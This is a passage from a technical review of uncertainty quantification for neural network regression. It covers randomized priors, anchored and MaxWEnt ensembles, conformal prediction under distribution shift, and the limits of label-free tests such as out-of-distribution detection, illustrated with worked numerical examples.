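Jain and colleagues prove that uniform sampling is the best choice in the worst case, when nothing is known about which inputs will arrive. But when there are many input variables, uniform sampling places very few points near the data. With 100 variables, each between 0 and 1, two random points are typically about 4 apart, and the region within a distance of 1 of a given training point fills less than 10⁻³⁹ of the space. Even with a million training points, uniform samples would almost never land that close to the data. Training could therefore make the ensemble's predictions differ in remote regions while they still agree just outside the data.

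Noisy copies stay close to the data, but they may lie in the wrong directions. In a power plant with 100 sensors, for example, the readings might depend almost entirely on two variables, air temperature and load. Adding independent noise to every sensor would break the usual relations between the readings, and on average only 2% of the squared displacement would be in directions that changes in temperature or load could cause. A heatwave would move all the readings together, so a network trained on the noisy copies might learn to widen its intervals for faulty sensors but keep them narrow on the hottest day.

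De Mathelin and colleagues object that methods based on synthetic inputs may not work on other kinds of unfamiliar input. A variant by Jain and colleagues partly addresses this by moving each sample one step towards where the ensemble's members agree more, so that training concentrates on places where the ensemble is overconfident. It had the best average rank on unfamiliar points in their nine standard data sets, but it can double the computation. Segonne and colleagues' approach needs a density estimate, which is hard to get with many inputs, though they report that even a coarse one helped. An analyst who knows what to expect, such as hotter days, could generate inputs of that kind.

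### Random functions and anchored weights

The members of an ensemble can also start from different assumptions about the function being learned. In *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer (2018) give each member its own fixed random network and train a second network so that the sum of the two fits the data.

Suppose the target at a training input is 10, and two members' random networks output 5 and −3 there. Their trainable networks learn to output 5 and 13, so both members predict 10. At a distant input, the random networks might output 20 and −15. Training never required the trainable networks to cancel those values, so the members will probably disagree.

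The members don't always disagree. If both parts of each member are straight lines, two noise-free observations are enough for the trainable line to cancel the random one everywhere. The members then agree, which is correct if the true function is a line. For linear models with Gaussian noise, Osband and colleagues prove that each member is an exact sample from the Bayesian posterior if the analyst also adds suitable noise to the training targets and penalises large weights.

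*Scalable Uncertainty Quantification for Deep Operator Networks using Randomized Priors* (2022) notes an edge case in which all members of an ensemble converge to the same weights and show no uncertainty, which can happen when the training loss has a single lowest point. Fixed random functions help because they give each member something different to fit.

The scale of the random functions sets the interval width far from the data. Doubling their outputs roughly doubles the disagreement there, while near the data the trainable networks still cancel them. Training data therefore contain little information about the right scale. *The Neural Testbed* (2021), a benchmark of simulated problems, finds that random functions are crucial for outperforming a plain ensemble at predicting several outcomes jointly. But the experimenters set the scale themselves and drew the functions from the same process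 that generated the data, which an analyst with real data doesn't know.

*Uncertainty in Neural Networks* (Pearce, Leibfried and colleagues, 2018) uses random weights instead of random functions. Ordinary training often penalises weights for being far from zero. In the paper's anchored ensembles, each member has its own set of weights drawn at random from the prior, and training penalises the member for moving away from them. The penalty on each weight is proportional to the noise variance divided by the weight's prior variance.

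Anchored ensembling gets the uncertainty right only in some cases. Suppose a single weight has prior variance v₀ and correct posterior variance v, and all the distributions are Gaussian. The variance across the ensemble is then v²/v₀, or v² when v₀ = 1.

| Correct variance | Variance across the anchored ensemble |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.01 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.81 |
| 1 (the data have no effect) | 1 |

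The ensemble is overconfident about weights that the data determine well, but correct about weights that the data don't affect. Adding noise to the training targets, as Osband and colleagues do, would supply exactly the missing variance in this case. In a ReLU network, the last row applies to a hidden unit that is inactive at every training input. If the unit becomes active at inputs farther out, the members disagree by as much as the prior allows. Pearce and colleagues argue that real networks partly meet the conditions for accurate uncertainty, but the analyst's choice of prior variance still determines how much the intervals widen.

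Osband and colleagues found that adding random functions worked significantly better than pulling the weights towards random values in their reinforcement-learning experiments, where a program learns by trial and error. They suggest this is because a network has a huge number of weights but few outputs, so it is easier to express prior beliefs about the outputs than about the weights.

### Spreading the weights as far as the data allow

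MaxWEnt, the method that de Mathelin and colleagues designed to represent as many consistent hypotheses as possible, minimises

average training loss − λ × entropy of the weights.

Entropy measures how spread out the distribution of the weights is. The analyst starts with a trained network, keeps its weights as the centre of the distribution, and gives each weight a random deviation of typical size φ. Training then adjusts only these sizes.

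In linear regression, the best sizes have a simple formula. Let a² be the average square of a feature in the training data. A deviation of size φ in that feature's weight adds a²φ² to the average squared error, and the entropy term rewards it with λ log φ². The two balance when φ² = λ/a². The variance of the predictions at a new input is therefore

λ × (sum over features of x²/a²).

If a feature is usually about 0.01 in training but equals 1 at the new input, it contributes 10,000λ instead of λ. In a deep network, hidden units that barely respond to the training data have the same effect, and de Mathelin and colleagues describe them as detectors of unfamiliar inputs.

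This version can't detect a new combination of familiar values. An improved version, MaxWEnt-SVD, applies the same idea to the directions in which the features vary together. For example, suppose two features are nearly equal at every training input. Each has an average square of 1, and they typically differ by 0.014. The variance of the predictions is then as follows.

| New input | MaxWEnt | MaxWEnt-SVD |
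|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 2λ | λ |
| (10, 10) | 200λ | 100λ |
| (1, −1) | 2λ | 20,000λ |

Both versions react to the extreme input (10, 10), but only the second reacts to (1, −1), which is like the rainy Saturday in the driver's records.

The setting λ multiplies the variance at every input, including familiar ones. In a comparable Bayesian approximation, the multiplier is the noise variance divided by the number of training points. Unlike a fixed λ, this multiplier shrinks as the data grow, which reduces the uncertainty.

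De Mathelin and colleagues fix λ at 10 divided by the number of weights, rather than choosing it by minimising the loss on held-out data, which would favour narrow distributions. They keep a version of the network only if its validation loss is within about two standard errors of the original network's. As in Jain and colleagues' method, the data limit how far the weights can spread before predictions on familiar inputs get worse, but they can't be used to determine how much spread is right for unfamiliar inputs.

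De Mathelin and colleagues tested MaxWEnt on the same wavy curve that Jain and colleagues used, with 100 training points in two clusters. The intervals from a deep ensemble, Monte Carlo dropout and a standard Bayesian network all widened outside the clusters but still missed a significant part of the true curve. MaxWEnt's intervals were wide enough to the left and right of the data but too narrow in the gap between the clusters. MaxWEnt-SVD's intervals also widened in the gap. They widen sharply at the edge of the data, but the analyst can soften this after training by clipping the random deviations at a chosen maximum. Depending on the maximum, the intervals ranged from the ordinary network's narrow ones to the full width, so the maximum is another setting that determines the width.

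They also compared methods on eight standard regression data sets. In the extrapolation test, they trained on the middle half of the data along its main direction of variation and treated the two ends as unfamiliar. In the gap test, they trained on the ends and treated the middle as unfamiliar. Each score below is the percentage of pairs of one familiar and one unfamiliar input in which the method gave the unfamiliar input the higher uncertainty. Guessing would score 50%.

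| Method | Extrapolation | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Deep ensemble | 75.9 | 67.6 |
| Jain and colleagues' ensemble | 75.6 | 64.5 |
| Anchored ensemble | 75.8 | 68.9 |
| MaxWEnt, one network | 77.6 | 59.0 |
| MaxWEnt-SVD, one network | 88.2 | 86.1 |
| MaxWEnt-SVD, five networks | 92.7 | 87.3 |

Two of the methods designed to widen intervals did no better overall than a plain ensemble. However, de Mathelin and colleagues chose those methods' settings by held-out loss, which they say favours narrow distributions, and did not do so for their own method. Some of MaxWEnt-SVD's lead may therefore come from how the settings were chosen. They ran each experiment only once per data set, but the lead is large. MaxWEnt-SVD also did far better than the others at recognising images from unfamiliar traffic cameras.

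The gain in detection came with worse predictions on familiar inputs. In the extrapolation test, the average negative log-likelihood on familiar data was −0.69 for the deep ensemble and −0.04 for five MaxWEnt-SVD networks (lower is better). The MaxWEnt-SVD networks' 95% intervals were on average more than 50 times as wide as the deep ensemble's, but covered only 82% of the true values, compared with 61% for the deep ensemble. A few very wide intervals probably account for most of that average width.

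With the clipping level chosen on validation data, the negative log-likelihood improved to −0.71 and the intervals were only 12% wider than the deep ensemble's, but coverage fell to 64%. De Mathelin and colleagues recommend using the full distribution to detect unfamiliar inputs and the clipped one to predict familiar ones. This approach works well for detection, but it doesn't give usable intervals for the inputs it flags.

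### Distance and feature collapse

A model can measure how far an input is from the training data instead of relying on disagreement between predictions. *Single-Model Uncertainties for Deep Learning* (2018) proposes orthonormal certificates, a collection of functions that all output approximately zero on the training data. A large output suggests that the input is unfamiliar. The functions have to differ from one another and can't be zero everywhere, because a function that always outputs zero would fit the training data but never detect an unfamiliar input.

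For the two nearly equal features in the MaxWEnt example, a suitable certificate is (x₁ − x₂)/√2. It is close to zero throughout the training data and equals 1.4 at (1, −1), so it detects that the features are no longer nearly equal. It is also zero at (10, 10), so it misses the extreme value there. Its output also isn't in the target's units. To widen a prediction interval for drive times, the analyst would have to choose how many minutes to add per unit of output, and the training data can't determine this because the output is near zero for all of it.

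Certificates usually work on a network's internal features rather than the raw inputs, which creates another problem. A network trained only for accuracy can discard any difference between inputs that doesn't help it predict the training targets. If it keeps only the sum of two input variables, then (1, 1) and (10, −8) have the same internal representation, a problem called feature collapse. Both points then get the same prediction and interval, whatever the later layers do.

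Spectral normalisation can prevent this. It limits how much each layer's weights can stretch the difference between two inputs. On its own, this limit stops distances from growing too much but doesn't stop them from shrinking to zero. Designers therefore combine it with residual layers, which add a correction g(x) to their input x instead of replacing it. If g stretches distances by at most a factor of c, and c is below 1, then

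(1 − c) × old distance ≤ new distance ≤ (1 + c) × old distance.

With c = 0.5 and four such layers, the distance between two inputs can grow by at most a factor of about 5 and shrink by at most a factor of 16, so two different inputs can no longer have the same representation.

The last layer can then be a Gaussian process that uses distances between representations. With a squared exponential kernel, the prior standard deviation again sets how far the intervals widen, and the length-scale sets how quickly. Training data from a narrow range may not be enough to determine either value. The limit on stretching also affects the widening because it changes the distances.

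Preserving distances brings back the problem of irrelevant inputs. If the driver's records include the car's mileage, every future drive will have a higher mileage than any past one, and a network that has to preserve distances will keep widening its intervals as the car ages. Feature collapse helps when it discards an irrelevant input, but it does harm if that input turns out to matter on unfamiliar inputs. Often there is no way to tell from familiar data alone whether it will.

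### Choosing the width

An analyst can sometimes use knowledge about the target to choose settings that familiar data can't determine. For example, if they know the usual range of commute times in a city, they can choose the scale of the random functions, the Gaussian process's prior variance or σy to match it.

An analyst can also hold back the edge of the training data and choose the setting that gives good coverage there. On the cubic, this would mean training between −3 and 3 and testing between 3 and 4. A network that follows the tangent from x = 3 predicts 54 at x = 4, but the true value is 64. The analyst might therefore add 10 to the half-width for each unit of distance from the data. After retraining on the full range, the network predicts 208 at x = 7, and the half-width there is 30 plus the usual 5.9 for noise. The interval runs from 172 to 244, and its upper end is still 99 below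 the true value, because the curve keeps steepening and the network's error grows by more than 10 per unit.

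## What can conformal prediction guarantee on unfamiliar inputs?

Conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and colleagues pioneered in the 1990s, sets the width of a model's intervals from its errors on labelled data kept out of training. It works with any model and guarantees coverage without assumptions about the noise or the true relation between inputs and outputs. But the guarantee requires new cases to come from the same distribution as the labelled ones, and unfamiliar inputs usually don't.

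### Coverage from ranks

In split conformal prediction, the analyst trains a model on part of the data and keeps the rest as a calibration set. Suppose the driver holds back 19 drives, predicts how long each one took and sorts the absolute errors. For a 95% interval, the driver uses the largest error, 5.4 minutes, as the half-width. If the model predicts 15 minutes for tomorrow's drive, the interval runs from 9.6 to 20.4 minutes.

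Tomorrow's error comes from the same source as the 19 calibration errors, so it is equally likely to take any of the 20 places in the sorted list. It has one chance in 20 of being the largest, so an interval whose half-width is the largest calibration error has 95% coverage. With n calibration points and a target coverage of 1 − α, the half-width is the kth smallest calibration error, where k is (1 − α)(n + 1) rounded up. If k exceeds n, the interval is infinite. At the 95% level this happens with 18 or fewer calibration points, because even with 18, a new error has a 1/19 chance (5.3%) of exceeding them all, which is more than the 5% allowed.

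The argument assumes only exchangeability, meaning that reordering the calibration cases and the new case does not change their joint probability. Independent draws from one distribution are exchangeable, but a drive at five in the morning is not exchangeable with 19 drives at eight.

The 95% is also an average over possible calibration sets. About 14% of calibration sets of 19 drives would give intervals that cover less than 90% of future drives. With 1,000 calibration drives, coverage would usually be within 1.4 percentage points of 95%.

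Exchangeability can fail even when the inputs look familiar. Lawal and colleagues predicted the remaining life of jet engines from data with many rows per engine. When they drew the calibration rows at random, most engines contributed to both training and calibration, which made the calibration errors too small. Coverage on new engines was 90% with this method and 96% when they held back whole engines for calibration. In the worst-covered range of remaining life, coverage was 78% and 90%, respectively. The intervals calibrated on random rows were about a quarter narrower, which made them look better.

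Only the calibration data, not the training data, have to resemble the new cases. *Robust Bayes-Assisted Conformal Prediction* (2026) studies models trained on a broad population and then calibrated for a particular subgroup. The driver could likewise calibrate the eight o'clock model on 19 early starts. The intervals might be wide, but they would have 95% coverage for early starts.

### Changing the score

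The basic method adds the same half-width to every prediction, so its intervals can't widen on unfamiliar inputs. On the cubic, calibration gives a half-width of about 5.9. That is far too small at x = 7, where a network that follows the tangent predicts 135 too low.

Analysts can make the interval's width vary between inputs by changing the score, which is the number they compute for each calibration case and then sort. One option is to divide each absolute error by the model's standard deviation σ(x). If the calibrated quantile of these ratios is q, the interval is the prediction plus or minus q × σ(x), which widens wherever σ(x) grows.

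Calibration sets only the multiplier q. For the five-member ensemble that follows the cubic closely, σ is 3 on familiar inputs and 5.2 at x = 7, and q is about 2. The interval would need a q of about 26 to reach the true value at x = 7, but this can't be learned from errors on calibration inputs between −4 and 4. If σ(x) is twice as large as it should be on familiar inputs but correct on unfamiliar ones, calibration even does harm, because it halves the width everywhere and leaves the intervals on unfamiliar inputs too narrow.

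Conformalised quantile regression (CQR) starts from a quantile model's lower and upper bounds. The score is how far the true value lies outside these bounds, and it is negative if the value lies inside. The analyst moves both bounds outwards by the calibrated quantile of the scores. If the model gives 11 to 18 minutes and the quantile is 0.8 minutes, the interval becomes 10.2 to 18.8 minutes. The interval's width varies with the scatter the quantile model learned, but the correction is the same at every input.

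### Adding epistemic uncertainty

Several recent methods try to make the conformal correction larger where the model's epistemic uncertainty is higher. Each has at least one version that keeps the coverage guarantee for exchangeable data, but none guarantees coverage outside the training support.

*Integrating Uncertainty Awareness into Conformalized Quantile Regression* (Rossellini, Barber and Willett, 2023) trains an ensemble of quantile models. The scaled version of its method, UACQR, corrects each bound by t times the standard deviation of the ensemble's estimates of that bound, and calibration sets t. In the percentile version, calibration determines how extreme an estimate to use, such as the 90th of 100 upper bounds sorted from lowest to highest.

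They tested both on simulated data with 100 points, few of them near x = 0, where the true curve oscillates rapidly. Over 150 repetitions at the 90% level, CQR's intervals covered far too few targets near zero and too many elsewhere, while both versions of UACQR had fairly even coverage. The percentile version had the best average interval score on seven of nine real data sets, all split at random. The scaled version barely differed from CQR, partly because the quantile models already covered nearly 90% of the targets and so needed little correction.

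The extra width on unfamiliar inputs depends on how well the quantile models cover familiar data. Suppose the standard deviation of the estimates is 0.5 minutes for familiar departure times and 5 minutes for an unfamiliar one. If t = 2, the correction is 1 minute at the familiar times and 10 at the unfamiliar one. But if the quantile models already cover well on familiar data, t is close to zero and the extra width nearly disappears everywhere. If they cover too much, t is negative, and the intervals shrink most where the estimates disagree most. The percentile version behaves similarly. If the quantile models cover well, calibration chooses estimates near the middle of the ensemble. If they cover too much, it chooses an upper bound below the ensemble's median and a lower bound above it, which again shrinks the intervals most where the estimates disagree most. Any finite bound from this version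 is one of the ensemble's own estimates, so it can't correct a mistake that all the members share. Rossellini and colleagues acknowledge that their approach measures the variance of the models and works best when bias is low.

EPICSCORE, from *Epistemic Uncertainty in Conformal Scores* (2025), fits a second model that predicts the distribution of the conformal score at each input and accounts for uncertainty due to limited data. With CQR scores, the correction varies with that uncertainty instead of being constant. Like the first model, the second has to extrapolate to unfamiliar inputs.

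Azizi, Bodik and colleagues (2025), in *CLEAR*, give the two kinds of uncertainty separate multipliers:

half-width = γ₁ × aleatoric half-width + γ₂ × epistemic half-width.

The method tries each ratio γ₂/γ₁ on a list, sets γ₁ to give the right coverage on held-out data, and keeps the ratio with the lowest quantile loss. On 17 real data sets with ten random splits each, its intervals were on average 28.3% and 17.5% narrower than those of two baselines that each used one kind of uncertainty, and coverage stayed at the nominal level. The main experiments used the same held-out data to choose γ₁ and the ratio, and the exact guarantee applies only to a modified version of the method.

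Familiar data may not determine how much weight to give the epistemic estimate relative to the aleatoric one. Suppose the correct half-width on familiar inputs is 5, the aleatoric estimate is 5 everywhere, and the epistemic estimate is 0.1 on familiar inputs and 10 on an unfamiliar one. After calibration, weight ratios of 1 and 5 both give a half-width of 5 on familiar inputs, but on the unfamiliar input they give about 15 and 50, respectively.

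*CREDO* (Cabezas, Sloman and colleagues, 2026), the newest of these methods, builds the epistemic part into the interval before calibration. It draws many plausible models from a Bayesian quantile network, each with its own lower and upper bounds. At each input, it discards the most extreme fraction of the bounds and uses the outermost of the rest. An adaptive version discards fewer when the nearest training inputs are far away. Calibration then moves the bounds by a constant amount, so a small correction leaves the epistemic widening in place, whereas in UACQR it removes the widening.

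Cabezas and colleagues compared the methods on 12 data sets, with 30 random splits each and a nominal level of 90%. They labelled the most isolated 5% of test inputs as outliers. The table shows their results averaged over the data sets. The width ratio compares the interval widths for the outliers with those for the most central 20% of test inputs.

| Method | Coverage on outliers | Width ratio |
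|---|---|---|
| CQR | 86.3% | 1.02 |
| UACQR, scaled | 87.8% | 1.06 |
| UACQR, percentile | 87.8% | 1.08 |
| EPICSCORE | 87.2% | 1.07 |
| CREDO | 89.8% | 1.15 |
| CREDO, adaptive | 89.5% | 1.15 |

CREDO did best on both measures, but the comparison favours it somewhat. It used a neural network, while the other methods used boosted trees, whose bounds stay constant beyond the last split points. The outliers also came from random splits of the data, so they were rare inputs from the training distribution rather than inputs outside its support. The benchmark by Lawal and colleagues tests conformal methods outside the training range, but it includes none of these four.

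### Weighting the calibration data

Another approach changes how much each calibration case counts. *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues, 2019) defines a weight w(x) for each input, equal to its probability density among new inputs divided by its density among calibration inputs. An input three times as common among new inputs as among calibration inputs has a weight of 3.

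The half-width is the smallest calibration error such that cases with errors no larger than it have at least 95% of the total weight. The total includes the weight of the new input, whose error is treated as infinite because its target value is unknown. If the relation between input and target hasn't changed and the weights are correct, coverage is again at least 95%.

The interval is infinite when the new input holds more than a share α of the total weight. If W is the sum of the calibration weights, this means

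w(x) / (W + w(x)) > α, or equivalently w(x) > W × α / (1 − α).

With 100 calibration points of weight 1 and a 95% level, the limit on a new input's weight is 100 × 0.05 / 0.95, or about 5.3. An input with a higher weight cannot get a finite interval, however small the calibration errors are. The limit is 11.1 at the 90% level and 1.01 at the 99% level.

Suppose the driver has 100 calibration drives, 90 at eight o'clock and 10 at nine, and will now leave at each time equally often. Each drive at eight gets a weight of 0.5/0.9 = 0.56 and each drive at nine gets 0.5/0.1 = 5, so the weights of the 100 drives add up to 100. A new drive at nine adds another 5, which is 4.8% of the new total of 105, so its interval's half-width is the largest calibration error. If only 9 of the 100 drives had been at nine, the weight for nine would be 5.6 and the new drive's share would be 5.3%, so the interval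 would be infinite.

A user can treat an infinite interval as abstention and take a measurement or ask an expert instead. But infinite intervals always contain the true value, so they count towards the guaranteed coverage. If a method abstains on 80% of inputs, it can reach 95% coverage overall even though only 75% of its finite intervals contain the true value.

Unequal weights also make the calibration set less informative. A common measure of this is the effective sample size,

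(sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights).

The driver's 100 drives have an effective sample size of about 36, because the ten drives at nine hold half of the weight. Lawal and colleagues found that when training and test inputs overlapped, small effective samples caused most of the abstention, rather than badly estimated weights.

Tibshirani and colleagues tested weighted conformal prediction on 1,503 measurements of noise from aircraft wing sections. They resampled the test data to make some inputs more common, and repeated this on 5,000 random splits, with intervals meant to cover 90% of outcomes. Ordinary split conformal prediction covered 90.2% without the shift and 82.2% with it. Weighting raised coverage under the shift to 90.8% with the true weights and 91.0% with estimated ones. Weighted coverage varied more from split to split than ordinary coverage did without the shift.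 It varied as much as the unweighted method's coverage did when the calibration set was reduced to the effective sample size of the weighted data.

To estimate weights, an analyst can train a classifier to distinguish new inputs from calibration inputs. If the classifier gives an input probability p of being new, that input's weight is proportional to p/(1 − p). This requires a batch of new inputs but not their true values. In the wing-section test, a random forest sometimes returned p = 1, which makes the weight infinite, so Tibshirani and colleagues capped p at 0.99. The cap was reasonable there because they had built the test so that the new and calibration inputs overlapped. In other data, a cap could stop the method from abstaining when it should.

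The guarantee also assumes that the distribution of new inputs doesn't depend on the training data. *Conformal Validity Guarantees Exist for Any Data Distribution* (2024) discusses extensions for cases where it does, for example when a program uses the trained model to choose which inputs to try next.

### Where weighting fails

Weighting can't extend the guarantee beyond the support of the calibration data. If the driver has never left at five in the morning, the density in the denominator is zero and the weight is undefined. Treating the weight as infinite makes the method abstain, which is appropriate because the calibration data contain no errors from such trips. Lawal and colleagues' version abstained on 98% of test points outside the training range.

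In practice, abstention depends on whether the classifier can distinguish the new inputs from the calibration inputs. Logistic regression on a single input, for example, produces weights that only rise or only fall as the input increases, unless the analyst adds further terms. Suppose half the driver's calibration drives start at eight and half at noon, and all the new drives start at ten. The best fit gives every departure time the same weight, so the method returns an ordinary finite interval for the new drives, even though no calibration drives started between eight and noon.

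Weighting inputs also can't correct for a conditional shift, and no check that uses only inputs can detect one. In the roadworks example, departure times stay the same, so every weight is 1 and the interval still misses every day.

### How much coverage can a shift cost?

Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability*, prove a limit on the loss of coverage that holds for any kind of shift, including conditional shift. The analyst chooses a weight wᵢ between 0 and 1 for each calibration case before seeing the data, for example by giving recent cases more weight, and the new case has a weight of 1. Then

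coverage ≥ 1 − α − Σ wᵢdᵢ / (1 + Σ wᵢ).

Here dᵢ measures how much the joint distribution of the errors changes when calibration case i and the new case are swapped. It is a total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they don't overlap. If the data are exchangeable, every dᵢ is 0 and the full guarantee holds.

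Suppose the roadworks began k drives ago and nothing else has changed. If each drive's weight is 0.99 times that of the next more recent drive, the loss of coverage is at most 0.99ᵏ. The bound guarantees only 58% coverage after 100 drives and 90% after 300. A factor of 0.9 would discount the old drives much faster, but the calibration weights would add up to less than 9, so the new drive would hold more than 10% of the total weight and every 95% interval would be infinite.

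Barber and colleagues tested the factor of 0.99 on 3,444 records of electricity transfers between two Australian states, with a nominal level of 90%. Ordinary conformal prediction covered 85.2% of the true values. Weighting raised coverage to 89.0% and made the intervals 7% wider on average. Weighting worked because true values kept arriving as conditions changed. Barber and colleagues also describe a method by Gibbs and Candès that raises the nominal level when recent coverage is too low and lowers it when coverage is too high. This method also needs a steady supply of true values.

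The bound is informative only if the analyst has reason to believe the heavily weighted cases resemble the new one. The textbook *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) also states that giving high weights to cases from a different distribution can hurt coverage.

The bound depends on errors rather than inputs, so it allows full coverage outside the training support if the model's errors there have the same distribution as its calibration errors. A fitted line would meet this condition if the true relation were that same line. On the cubic, calibration errors are mostly below 6 but errors at x = 7 are around 135, so the distances are almost 1 and the bound guarantees nothing. An analyst can't tell which case applies without true values from the new region. Barber and colleagues state that, without further assumptions, no method can guarantee coverage for a distribution that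 bears no resemblance to the training data.

### Assuming a limit on the shift

One such assumption limits the size of the shift. Barber and colleagues cite work by Cauchois and colleagues that assumes the new distribution lies within a chosen f-divergence of the training distribution. An f-divergence is a measure of how much two distributions differ, such as total variation distance. The analyst then makes the intervals wide enough for the worst distribution within the limit.

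If the calibration set is large and the distribution of errors shifts by at most 3% in total variation distance, coverage falls by at most 3 percentage points, so intervals calibrated at 98% still cover at least 95% of outcomes. If the shift could exceed 5%, more than 5% of the errors could lie beyond any finite bound, so only an infinite interval can guarantee 95% coverage.

The analyst could instead assume a limit on how much more common any group of cases becomes. If no group becomes more than twice as common, the miss rate can at most double, so calibrating at 97.5% is enough for 95% coverage. A limit of ten requires calibrating at 99.5%, which needs at least 199 calibration points. That same level guarantees 95% coverage for every group that makes up at least 10% of the population. The assumption rules out extrapolation, because cases that could not have appeared in the calibration data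 would become infinitely more common.

If the analyst uses plain absolute errors as scores, a robust interval is equally wide at familiar and unfamiliar inputs, because the assumed limit only changes which calibration error sets the width. Calibration data from the old conditions also can't show whether that limit holds. Checking it takes labelled cases from the new conditions, and an analyst who can collect 19 of those could calibrate on them directly and get a finite 95% interval without assuming a limit.

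## What do tests without labels measure?

Comparing these methods by coverage or Winkler score requires true values, which are usually missing for the unfamiliar inputs where a method has to extrapolate. For example, the driver's interval for a five o'clock start ran from about 2 to 28 minutes. Until someone makes that trip, nobody can check whether the interval was too narrow, too wide or about right.

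Researchers therefore use substitute tests. Some check whether the intervals widen on unfamiliar inputs, or whether the model's uncertainty separates those inputs from familiar ones. Others choose the true function themselves, so they know the correct value for every input, or collect many labels for the same input. A method can pass several of these tests even if its intervals almost never contain the true value.

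### Checking only the width

Liu and colleagues judged PI3NN by dividing the average interval width on the training data by the interval width at each new input, so a lower score meant more widening. On flights from the largest US airports, PI3NN scored 0.24 and deep evidential regression scored 0.98.

This score doesn't use true values, so an analyst can lower it just by multiplying the interval widths. Making every evidential interval for the largest airports four times as wide would lower the score to about 0.25, level with PI3NN's, although the analyst would have learned nothing about delays there. Multiplying the widths by 1,000 would lower it to about 0.001, which looks even better. Because the score never gets worse as the intervals widen, it can't be used to choose a multiplier.

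A correct method can also fail a width test. In the earlier example with only two possible functions, the correct 95% interval was 3.9 wide at both x = 1 and x = 1,000,000. It would score 1 at both points, the worst possible result.

Width tests can still catch one fault. If a user has good reason to expect larger errors on some inputs but the intervals there are no wider than usual, the method isn't responding to whatever makes those inputs difficult.

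### Ranking unfamiliar inputs above familiar ones

The most common test without labels is out-of-distribution (OOD) detection. Researchers mix held-out familiar inputs with inputs from another source and measure how well the model's uncertainty separates the two groups. *probly* (Hofman, Damke and colleagues, 2026), which presents a software package and benchmark for uncertainty methods, describes this as the usual proxy for the quality of epistemic uncertainty. The reasoning is that epistemic uncertainty, which comes from a lack of knowledge, should be highest on inputs from a distribution the model was not trained on.

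The standard measure is the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. For every uncertainty threshold, the curve plots the share of unfamiliar inputs above the threshold against the share of familiar inputs above it. The area equals the probability that a randomly chosen unfamiliar input has higher uncertainty than a randomly chosen familiar one, with ties counting as half. A perfect detector has an AUROC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5.

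Suppose three familiar inputs have intervals 4, 5 and 6 minutes wide, and three unfamiliar ones have intervals 5.5, 7 and 9 minutes wide. The unfamiliar interval is wider in eight of the nine possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.89. The AUROC depends only on the order of the widths. Dividing all six by 100 would leave it at 0.89, although the intervals would then miss almost every true value. Widening the last interval from 9 minutes to 9,000 wouldn't change it either. A method whose unfamiliar intervals were all 1% wider than its widest familiar one would have a perfect score.

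Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty*, set out what an ideal detector would compute. It is the ratio

density of x among the unfamiliar inputs / density of x among the familiar inputs.

By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, no score catches more unfamiliar inputs at a given rate of false alarms than the ratio of the unfamiliar inputs' density to the familiar inputs' density. Neither density involves the target, so the ideal detector doesn't need a predictive model. For example, a detector that read only the car's mileage would have an AUROC of 1, because mileage is higher on every future drive than on any past one, even though mileage doesn't indicate how long the drive will take.

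The density ratio also doesn't shrink as the model learns more. With 2,500 training points and a true relation that was a straight line, the correct interval at x = 45 was barely wider than the one in the middle of the data, but the density ratio at x = 45 was still infinite because no training input came from there.

Paplhám and colleagues illustrate the difference with a one-dimensional regression problem in which they know the true function, the noise and the training density. The function oscillates quickly in one region, the noise is large in another, and training data are sparse in a third. They compared the 20% of inputs with the highest density ratio with the 20% where the fitted curve was furthest from the true one. At most about half of the inputs in one set were also in the other.

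Results on real data also depend on the task. In the image-classification benchmark by Hofman and colleagues, a single ordinary network was highly competitive at deciding which familiar images to leave unclassified. But several methods, including a deep ensemble, clearly beat it at detecting images very unlike the training data.

OOD detection is a reasonable test for a system that only has to raise a warning, but it can't show whether 95% intervals contain the true value 95% of the time.

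### Who picks the unfamiliar inputs?

The density ratio depends on which unfamiliar inputs the researcher chooses, so a different choice can favour a different method. In the tests by de Mathelin and colleagues, the simpler version of MaxWEnt narrowly beat a deep ensemble when the unfamiliar inputs lay at the two ends of the data, but clearly lost when they lay in the gap between those ends.

Researchers can also make the task very easy. In *Revisiting Neural Activation Coverage for Uncertainty Estimation*, Franke, Förster and colleagues (2026) adapted to regression a detection method that scores an input by how rarely the network's units have responded in a similar way to familiar data. They made unfamiliar inputs for ten standard data sets by adding random noise, centred four standard deviations above zero, to every variable. At that distance, a detector that used only one bell-shaped variable,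 and not the network, would have an AUROC above 0.99. The noise also pushes every variable upwards, so the test contains few inputs like the rainy Saturday, where each value is ordinary and only the combination is new.

The adapted method's uncertainty had the strongest correlation with the familiar-or-unfamiliar label on six of the ten data sets, ahead of an ensemble and Monte Carlo dropout. Franke and colleagues had tuned the adapted method's settings on a separate batch of artificial inputs, which may have helped.

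They then dropped the artificial inputs and compared each method's uncertainty with its squared error on familiar test data. The adapted method had the weakest correlation of the three on seven of the ten data sets. They take this as a sign that it responds specifically to unfamiliar inputs. That is a reasonable goal for a detector, but a prediction interval has to be wide where errors are large, and this method would be poor at identifying those places.

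Unfamiliar images can also be easy to detect partly because they come from a different source, not only because of what they show. Paplhám and colleagues tested models that estimate age from photographs of faces. As unfamiliar inputs, they used web images of drawings, dolls and animals, which have no age to estimate. A simple classifier trained on the network's internal features distinguished these images from the usual photographs with an AUROC of 0.98. But the same kind of classifier also distinguished the usual photographs from ordinary face photographs taken from the same web source, with an AUROC of 0.94. The drawings and dolls were therefore detectable partly because of the source's style. Content mattered too, because within that source a classifier separated the faces from the images without an age with an AUROC of 0.96.

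Rankings of methods can be fairly stable from one set of unfamiliar images to another. In the same study, rankings on images that resembled the training data and rankings on images that didn't had a correlation of 0.92 for one data set and 0.74 for another, where 1 means the same order. But an individual method can still perform very badly on some data. DDU, which scores an image by how rare its internal features are, had the best average AUROC on a group of eight image data sets, at 0.92. On the face data, with photographs of places and objects as the unfamiliar inputs, its AUROC was 0.22, which means it usually rated those photographs as more familiar than the faces.

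### Inventing the truth

A researcher who invents the true function knows its value everywhere and can therefore compute coverage and the Winkler score at any input, including those far outside the training data. But the training data don't determine how the function continues there, so which intervals look right depends on the function the researcher chose.

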